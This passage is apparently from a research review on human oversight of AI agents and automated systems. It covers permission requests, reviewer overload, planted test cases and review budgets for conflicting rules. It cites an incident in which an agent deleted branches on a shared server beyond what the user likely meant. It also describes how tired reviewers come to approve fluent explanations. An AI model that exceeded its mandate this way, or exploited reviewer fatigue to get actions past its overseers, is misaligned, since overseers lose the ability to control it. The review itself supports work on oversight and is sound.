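Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most requests with a single review at the end. Their file system holds back all the agent's changes until the user has seen the final list. It interrupts only when the agent wants to read something sensitive, such as a password, because that can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The main results cover interruptions and the agents' ability to correct their own mistakes, not whether people would read a long list of changes more carefully than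 a series of short requests. In Wu's survey, 55% of developers found large changes, or changes to many files, difficult to review.

Some actions are harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later requests permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

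To see what reviewers need, the researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different kind of request. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
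| **The exact details of the action as well** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| **Also the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| **The same facts, arranged around the combined effect** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version stated the consequence plainly: the action would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, since the group with a short description could not see the user's instructions and often had no way to spot the violation. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is thin. After adjustment, the last version did 7.9 percentage points better than the one before it, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved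 7 of 30 harmful actions with either version.

Better requests also take longer to read. At 50 requests a session, a developer would spend about 14 minutes on the short descriptions or about 28 on the consequence summaries. The volunteers made only 12 decisions, knew that their job was to review, and were shown violations half the time. Developers in the middle of their own work may not read the summary at all.

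### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can present a plan for a task before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but users could also reject plans more often because plans are wrong more often, easier to read, or less frequent.

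The best-supported explanation is that plans are more often wrong, at least in the sense that the user wants something different. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users can spot a misunderstanding in a plan before the agent has done any work, when changing course is still easy. Once they have accepted the plan, most of the commands that follow from it should be acceptable too. Some of the 39% may also be requests for a revised plan, which the user would not consider a refusal.

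Plans are probably easier to judge as well. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the developer knows what result they want. Judging a shell command takes technical knowledge, and the command's effects may depend on files that the request does not show. Reviewers in Yan's experiment and in the one by Hossain and colleagues caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, and both experiments gave at least some groups plain descriptions of the action or its effect. But those reviewers also saw far more requests that deserved refusal, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the wording.

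There is little evidence that plans get more attention because they are rarer. A developer may see one plan and dozens of commands in the same task, and if people get used to requests in general, they would review commands less carefully than plans. But testers who saw the planted command early in a session still approved it about 83% of the time, so having seen few requests was not enough to make them read it.

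A high rejection rate for plans also doesn't guarantee that users would catch a dangerous step. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user told the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate copies of a project's code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A plan to "delete old branches" would have looked reasonable, and the mistake would have been visible only in the command. The user would have missed it if asked to approve only the plan, and might also have missed it among dozens of harmless requests if asked to approve every command.

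Researchers could compare the two kinds of review directly by randomly assigning developers to see the same serious fault either in the plan or in a later command, and counting how many in each group notice it. None of these studies did so.

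## How far the evidence limits the escalation of conflicts between rules

None of the research on alerts, alarms and permission requests measured how well people settle conflicts between rules, or how many of these cases they can handle in a day. But it suggests three conditions a designer can check. The review time has to fit the hours available, enough of the cases have to deserve a real decision, and reviewers have to keep catching planted test cases as the volume grows.

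### A budget for 200 conflicts a day

Suppose a group of hospitals runs the program that handled the request for Karli's medical records. The program makes 10,000 decisions a day, and in 2% of them its rule about sending records to named carers conflicts with its rule about confidential records. If a records officer needs five minutes per conflict, the 200 conflicts take 16.7 hours. An officer with four hours a day for this work can settle 48 of them, which is 24% of the conflicts and 0.48% of all decisions.

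In general, the largest share of decisions that a system can escalate is

Escalation limit = review time available ÷ (number of decisions × time per case)

| Minutes per case | Hours needed for 200 cases | Cases one officer can settle in four hours | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 240 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 16.7 | 48 | 0.48% |
| 15 | 50 | 16 | 0.16% |

The limit depends heavily on the time per case, so a designer should measure that time on real conflicts before choosing a rate. The alarm targets for control rooms can't replace this measurement, because operators in the simulator tests spent well under a minute on a typical alarm. In the one-minute row, one officer can clear all 200 conflicts only by spending about a minute on each, and there is a risk that an officer under pressure will reach that speed by reading less.

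Forty-eight cases is also a maximum, because it leaves the officer no spare time. If cases arrive at random during the four hours, the queueing formula for alarms applies here too. An officer who is busy 80% of the time settles about 38 cases, and a relative waits 25 minutes on average for an answer.

Some systems need far more review than such a budget allows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long tasks, cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At five minutes per decision, reviewing 29.6% of the hospital program's decisions would take about 247 hours a day. The tasks were different, but the gap between the two systems suggests that a designer cannot predict from accuracy alone how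 much review a system needs.

When there are more conflicts than the officer can settle, the program has to choose which to send. If it sends them as they come up, the first 48 use up the officer's time whether or not they are important. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as a decision the system makes case by case, under a budget, without knowing which cases will come later that day. It predicts that reviewers will examine each case more carefully if they have fewer to review, but acknowledges that it has no measurements of reviewers' time or of the errors they miss.

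The program could choose which cases to send for human review by their type or by how confident it is. *READY or Not* (2026), the source of the comparison between the two systems, tested both approaches on business tasks. As an example of what to avoid, it included a policy that sent people every case in which the system had reached no definite verdict. Averaged over 496 settings, this policy required review of 48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0% for a policy based on a confidence signal. So a simple rule such as "send every conflict about a child's records" does not have to take more review time than a more elaborate one.

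### Which conflicts deserve a decision

A conflict is worth sending to a person if that person might settle it differently from the program's default. Suppose the default is to withhold the records. The hospitals can give officers a random sample of conflicts without showing them the default, and count how often they decide to release. By the rule for when checking is worthwhile, if each wrongly withheld file leads to two hours of complaints and corrections, five minutes of review is justified when the default would be wrong in more than 1 in 24 cases (4.2%). If a mistake could harm a patient, a much lower error rate would justify the review.

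Many conflicts probably have the same answer each time, and the hospitals could settle those with a rule. This would remove a smaller share of the work than of the cases, because the repeated cases tend to be the easy ones. Suppose 120 of the 200 daily conflicts are familiar and take three minutes each, and the other 80 take eight. The average is five minutes, as before. A rule that settles the 120 removes 60% of the cases but only 36% of the work. The remaining 80 still need 10.7 hours, and an officer with four hours can settle 30 cases a day instead of 48.

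Designers can find some conflicts before the system runs. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a tool that checks written rules against each other. In one example, a program is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient's consent settings change to forbid it. Stopping would break the monitoring rule and continuing would break the consent rule, so the controller gets stuck. A team that finds this conflict at the design stage can discuss it at length and settle it once, instead of repeatedly sending it to a reviewer who has a few minutes for each case. The tool can only check rules and situations that someone has written down, so it will miss some conflicts.

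### Test cases with a known answer

An officer's rulings do not show whether the officer read the files, so the hospitals would need to plant test cases, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. But a conflict between rules has no obviously wrong option, so a planted conflict needs a hidden fact that determines the correct ruling.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests AI agents on dilemmas, and one of its methods would also work for testing people. The method adds context to a dilemma so that everyone affected agrees on one option and the relevant authority explicitly permits it. In the hospital example, a planted file could include a recent note in which the patient asks staff to send her mother everything. An officer who reads the file will release it instead of accepting the default, which is to withhold it.

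Suppose officers catch 90% of planted cases when they settle 24 conflicts a day, and the hospitals want to know whether this falls to 70% at 48 a day. They need about 60 planted cases at each volume to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At two planted cases a day, one officer would need 30 working days at each volume. The planted cases take only ten minutes of the officer's four hours, but the test is slow and will miss small declines unless the hospitals combine results from several officers. They should also assign the high and low volumes to weeks at random, so that they don't mistake the effect of a busy season for an effect of volume.

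Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). They warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well only on the measure. An officer who knows that planted files usually contain a recent note could look for recent notes and skip the rest. Similarly, in Becker's search experiments, planted targets mainly helped people find real targets of the same kind. The hidden fact should therefore vary from case to case.

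An older objection comes from Bainbridge (1983), who considers in *Ironies of Automation* the common suggestion that operators would stay alert if they had more to detect. She thinks it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The solution is probably to tell officers in advance that some cases are tests and to identify each one as soon as they have answered. Airport X-ray screeners are tested in a similar way, with software that adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and then reveals that it was a test. Their task is easier to test, however, because a gun is forbidden in every bag. A planted conflict shows only whether the officer read the file, not how well they judge cases where the rules are evenly balanced.

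Reviewers need to be tested routinely with planted cases, because waiting for a real failure takes too long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents can overwhelm their reviewers long before any particular error gets through.

### A car that hands over its conflicts

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a driverless vehicle passes some conflicts to a person. In this model, a vehicle faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, no available option clearly meets its goals better than the others. Designers decide in advance which goals the vehicle may trade off on its own and in what circumstances.

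In one example, a car on a motorway may balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow on its own. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that the journey will exceed this limit, it requests the driver's input. If it is 70% confident that it has to leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

For a handover, the car estimates how late an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives. It explains the conflict to the driver or a remote operator, and it records new or unresolved conflicts so that the people who write the rules can deal with them later.

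This design exists only on paper, and Rakow and colleagues leave open how to tell when such a vehicle has failed morally. The design sets conditions for each handover but doesn't limit how many one person receives. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) similarly proposes inserting human review between an agent and two clashing obligations, so that the review absorbs the conflict. Such a design works only if the reviewer has time to deal with the conflict.

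### How conflicts differ from alerts

A drug alert is false if the order is safe, but a real conflict between two rules exists whichever way the reviewer decides. A low positive predictive value therefore cannot lead reviewers to ignore conflicts in quite the way that false alarms do.

However, a program can also be mistaken about whether its rules clash. Rakow and colleagues distinguish actual conflicts from those an agent only believes it faces because it doesn't know about an option that satisfies every goal. Karli might have marked only one clinic's notes confidential, and then the program could send the rest without breaking a rule. A request about that file would be a false alarm in the ordinary sense. In the motorway example, if the car's 85% confidence is accurate, at most 15% of its requests about journey time are false alarms, far below the 98% of alerts that were false in the drug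 example. Still, a real conflict may be trivial or have an answer so obvious that no one needed to review it.

A reviewer of a conflict also has to choose between two rules, not just confirm an action. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes a long-standing view in philosophy that people can usually resolve such conflicts by judging how relevant and how strong each obligation is in the particular case. That takes thought and is hard to do by reflex if the screen presents both options equally.

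Conflicts also take longer to settle than alerts and are probably more varied. The Australian doctors who dismissed alerts without reading them could recognise each one by its title, colour or layout. If every conflict raises a new question, the reviewer has nothing to recognise, and studies of habituation may be of little use in predicting the reviewer's behaviour.

### How conflicts come to resemble alerts

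The conflicts are less varied than they may seem, because all 200 in the hospital example come from one pair of rules and the officer sees the same two entries every time. An officer who settles 48 cases a day for 220 days a year also handles about 10,600 cases, more than twice the 4,200 reminders that a typical clinician in the New York study received.

A default makes an escalated conflict between rules more like a request for approval. A design with a time limit needs a fallback in case nobody answers, and a designer may be tempted to show the fallback as the recommended option. The officer can then approve it with one click instead of choosing between the two rules. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's recommendation, but this would use more of the time budget.

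Reviewers of conflicts also rarely find out that they were wrong. If an officer wrongly withholds a file, the mother may give up, and the officer would then never learn of the mistake. Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which simulates tired reviewers, limits its claims to cases like this, in which the judgement is subjective and the consequences appear late. When the right answer eventually becomes known, as in bank fraud, an organisation can compare people and software against it and use whichever does better.

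Turan also had a language model play three reviewers who labelled 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The reviewers were simulated, but the result suggests that a record of rulings may contain no correct answers to learn from.

The simulation gives only weak support for a very low rate of escalation, and it does not support sending only 0.48% of actions for review. It assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, called the reviewer's capacity, and gets steadily worse after that. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of actions for review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while sending everything let 39% through. Even with a capacity of ten, the best policy sent 64%. These rates were pushed up because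 the software that scored the actions was poor at recognising danger.

Without feedback, reviewers may also be overconfident. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular case.

The limit set by reviewers' time applies fully to conflicts between rules, because it is only arithmetic. The evidence on false alarms applies when the program flags conflicts that do not exist, or when reviewers almost never depart from the default. Habituation is much less certain to carry over. This seems likely when conflicts repeat and the screen recommends an answer, and less likely when reviewers see mixed cases with no recommendation. Nobody appears to have tested either case, so reviewers' responses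 to planted conflicts would be the most direct evidence a designer could collect.

### Theory and law on human oversight

Bainbridge explains why conflicts between rules tend to end up with people. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators, often with little support. That includes conflicts that nobody managed to settle with a third rule. Bainbridge also observes that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, partly because people lose track of the situation. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has to act on minimal information, and a records officer who opens a stranger's file has much the same difficulty.

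Part of Bainbridge's argument does not fit conflicts between rules, however. She was mainly concerned with operators who monitor a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do, which she calls an impossible task. An officer who settles conflicts is doing something the program could not do. Bainbridge also notes that frequent alarms give operators practice, while the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training because people seldom have to step in. With a very low escalation rate, such as two conflicts a month, an officer may therefore be fresh but out of practice, and would need regular exercises.

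Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

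Green mentions a case in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so oversight does not always fail. His argument also assumes that an agency can decline to use the algorithm, but when two hospital rules clash, someone or something has to settle the clash, with or without a program. His remedy still fits well, because measured review times, the share of defaults that officers reverse and the results of planted cases are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce.

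Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the problem through the individual reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must deliver high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

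Knowing about automation bias does little to protect an officer who has four hours for 200 conflicts. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the hospital example, the provider decides whether the screen recommends an answer, but the hospitals decide how many officers to employ. However, the Article requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and a regulator could reasonably ask how an overseer can interpret output correctly in one minute per case.

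Mitchell and colleagues, who make the most pessimistic case, argue that supervising AI agents erodes the skills supervision requires, because people who use agents do less of the underlying work and lose track of what is going on. They also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever comes with a fluent explanation, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and further training favours fluent explanations over sound actions.

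They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Still, there is some evidence of adaptation. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often, which suggests that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. A records officer cannot adapt in this way, because the officer sees only the cases that the program sends.

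Loss of skill is less of a worry for conflicts, because weighing two rules is practice in judgement, at least when the screen does not suggest an answer. The feedback loop is more worrying, because if the hospitals write new rules from past rulings, and tired officers have been accepting the default, the rulings will show near-perfect agreement on an answer that nobody considered. The hospitals should therefore base new rules only on rulings that officers made without seeing the default.

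### Cases beyond the limit

When one officer settles 48 of 200 daily conflicts, 152 remain. The program can make them wait, refuse the requests or apply a default that picks one of the rules, and each option favours somebody.

Waiting works only if the overload is temporary. After five days the backlog would be 760 cases, or 63 hours of work. Nobody releases the records in the meantime, so in practice waiting has the same effect as following the confidentiality rule. In other settings waiting can favour the opposite side. In one scenario in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, an environmental-monitoring agent detects a developing leak at an industrial site, and the leak continues if the agent waits for a person.

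Refusing to release a patient's records breaks the rule that named carers receive them, even though it looks neutral because the program does nothing. Refusal may harm a carer who needs to know the patient's doses, just as releasing a file may harm a patient who wanted to keep it private.

A default can come from a ranking of values, which then decides the outcome. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a hypothetical smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and alert the police. The household, the manufacturer and the law each contribute norms, and software works out which arguments are compatible. In the paper's illustration, legality ranks highest and the home alerts the police. The same method would tell only the parents if the family's autonomy came first. Liao and colleagues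 assume that someone has supplied the ranking.

In a later account of this design, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the software first examines how the stakeholders' arguments affect each other and then combines their norms. It applies rules about whose view takes precedence only if both steps fail. This never takes a reviewer's time, but someone still has to set those rules in advance.

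Designers can lower the stakes of cases that go unreviewed. *Relic* (2026), on organisations made up of AI agents, suggests that a system awaiting a decision could slow down, or carry on with everything except irreversible actions. The paper on dyadic morality proposes splitting a decision into stages when an agent cannot meet both obligations at once. The hospital program could send Karli's mother the list of current medicines today and hold back the rest until an officer has reviewed it, although even the list might reveal what Karli wanted to keep private. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for plants where shutting down is simple and cheap, and the same reasoning supports automatic refusal when a delay does little harm and the requester can ask again.

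The default settles the 76% of conflicts in the example that never reach an officer, so the hospitals need to know how often it is wrong. The 48 cases that an officer reviews will not show this if the program picks the most serious ones. The hospitals could reserve eight of the 48 places for conflicts chosen at random from all 200, and hide the default from the officer. After 20 working days they would have 160 rulings, enough to estimate how often officers reject the default to within about eight percentage points. If officers rejected it in 40% of these cases, the program would probably be settling up to 60 conflicts a day in a way officers would reject, and the hospitals would need a different default or more officers.
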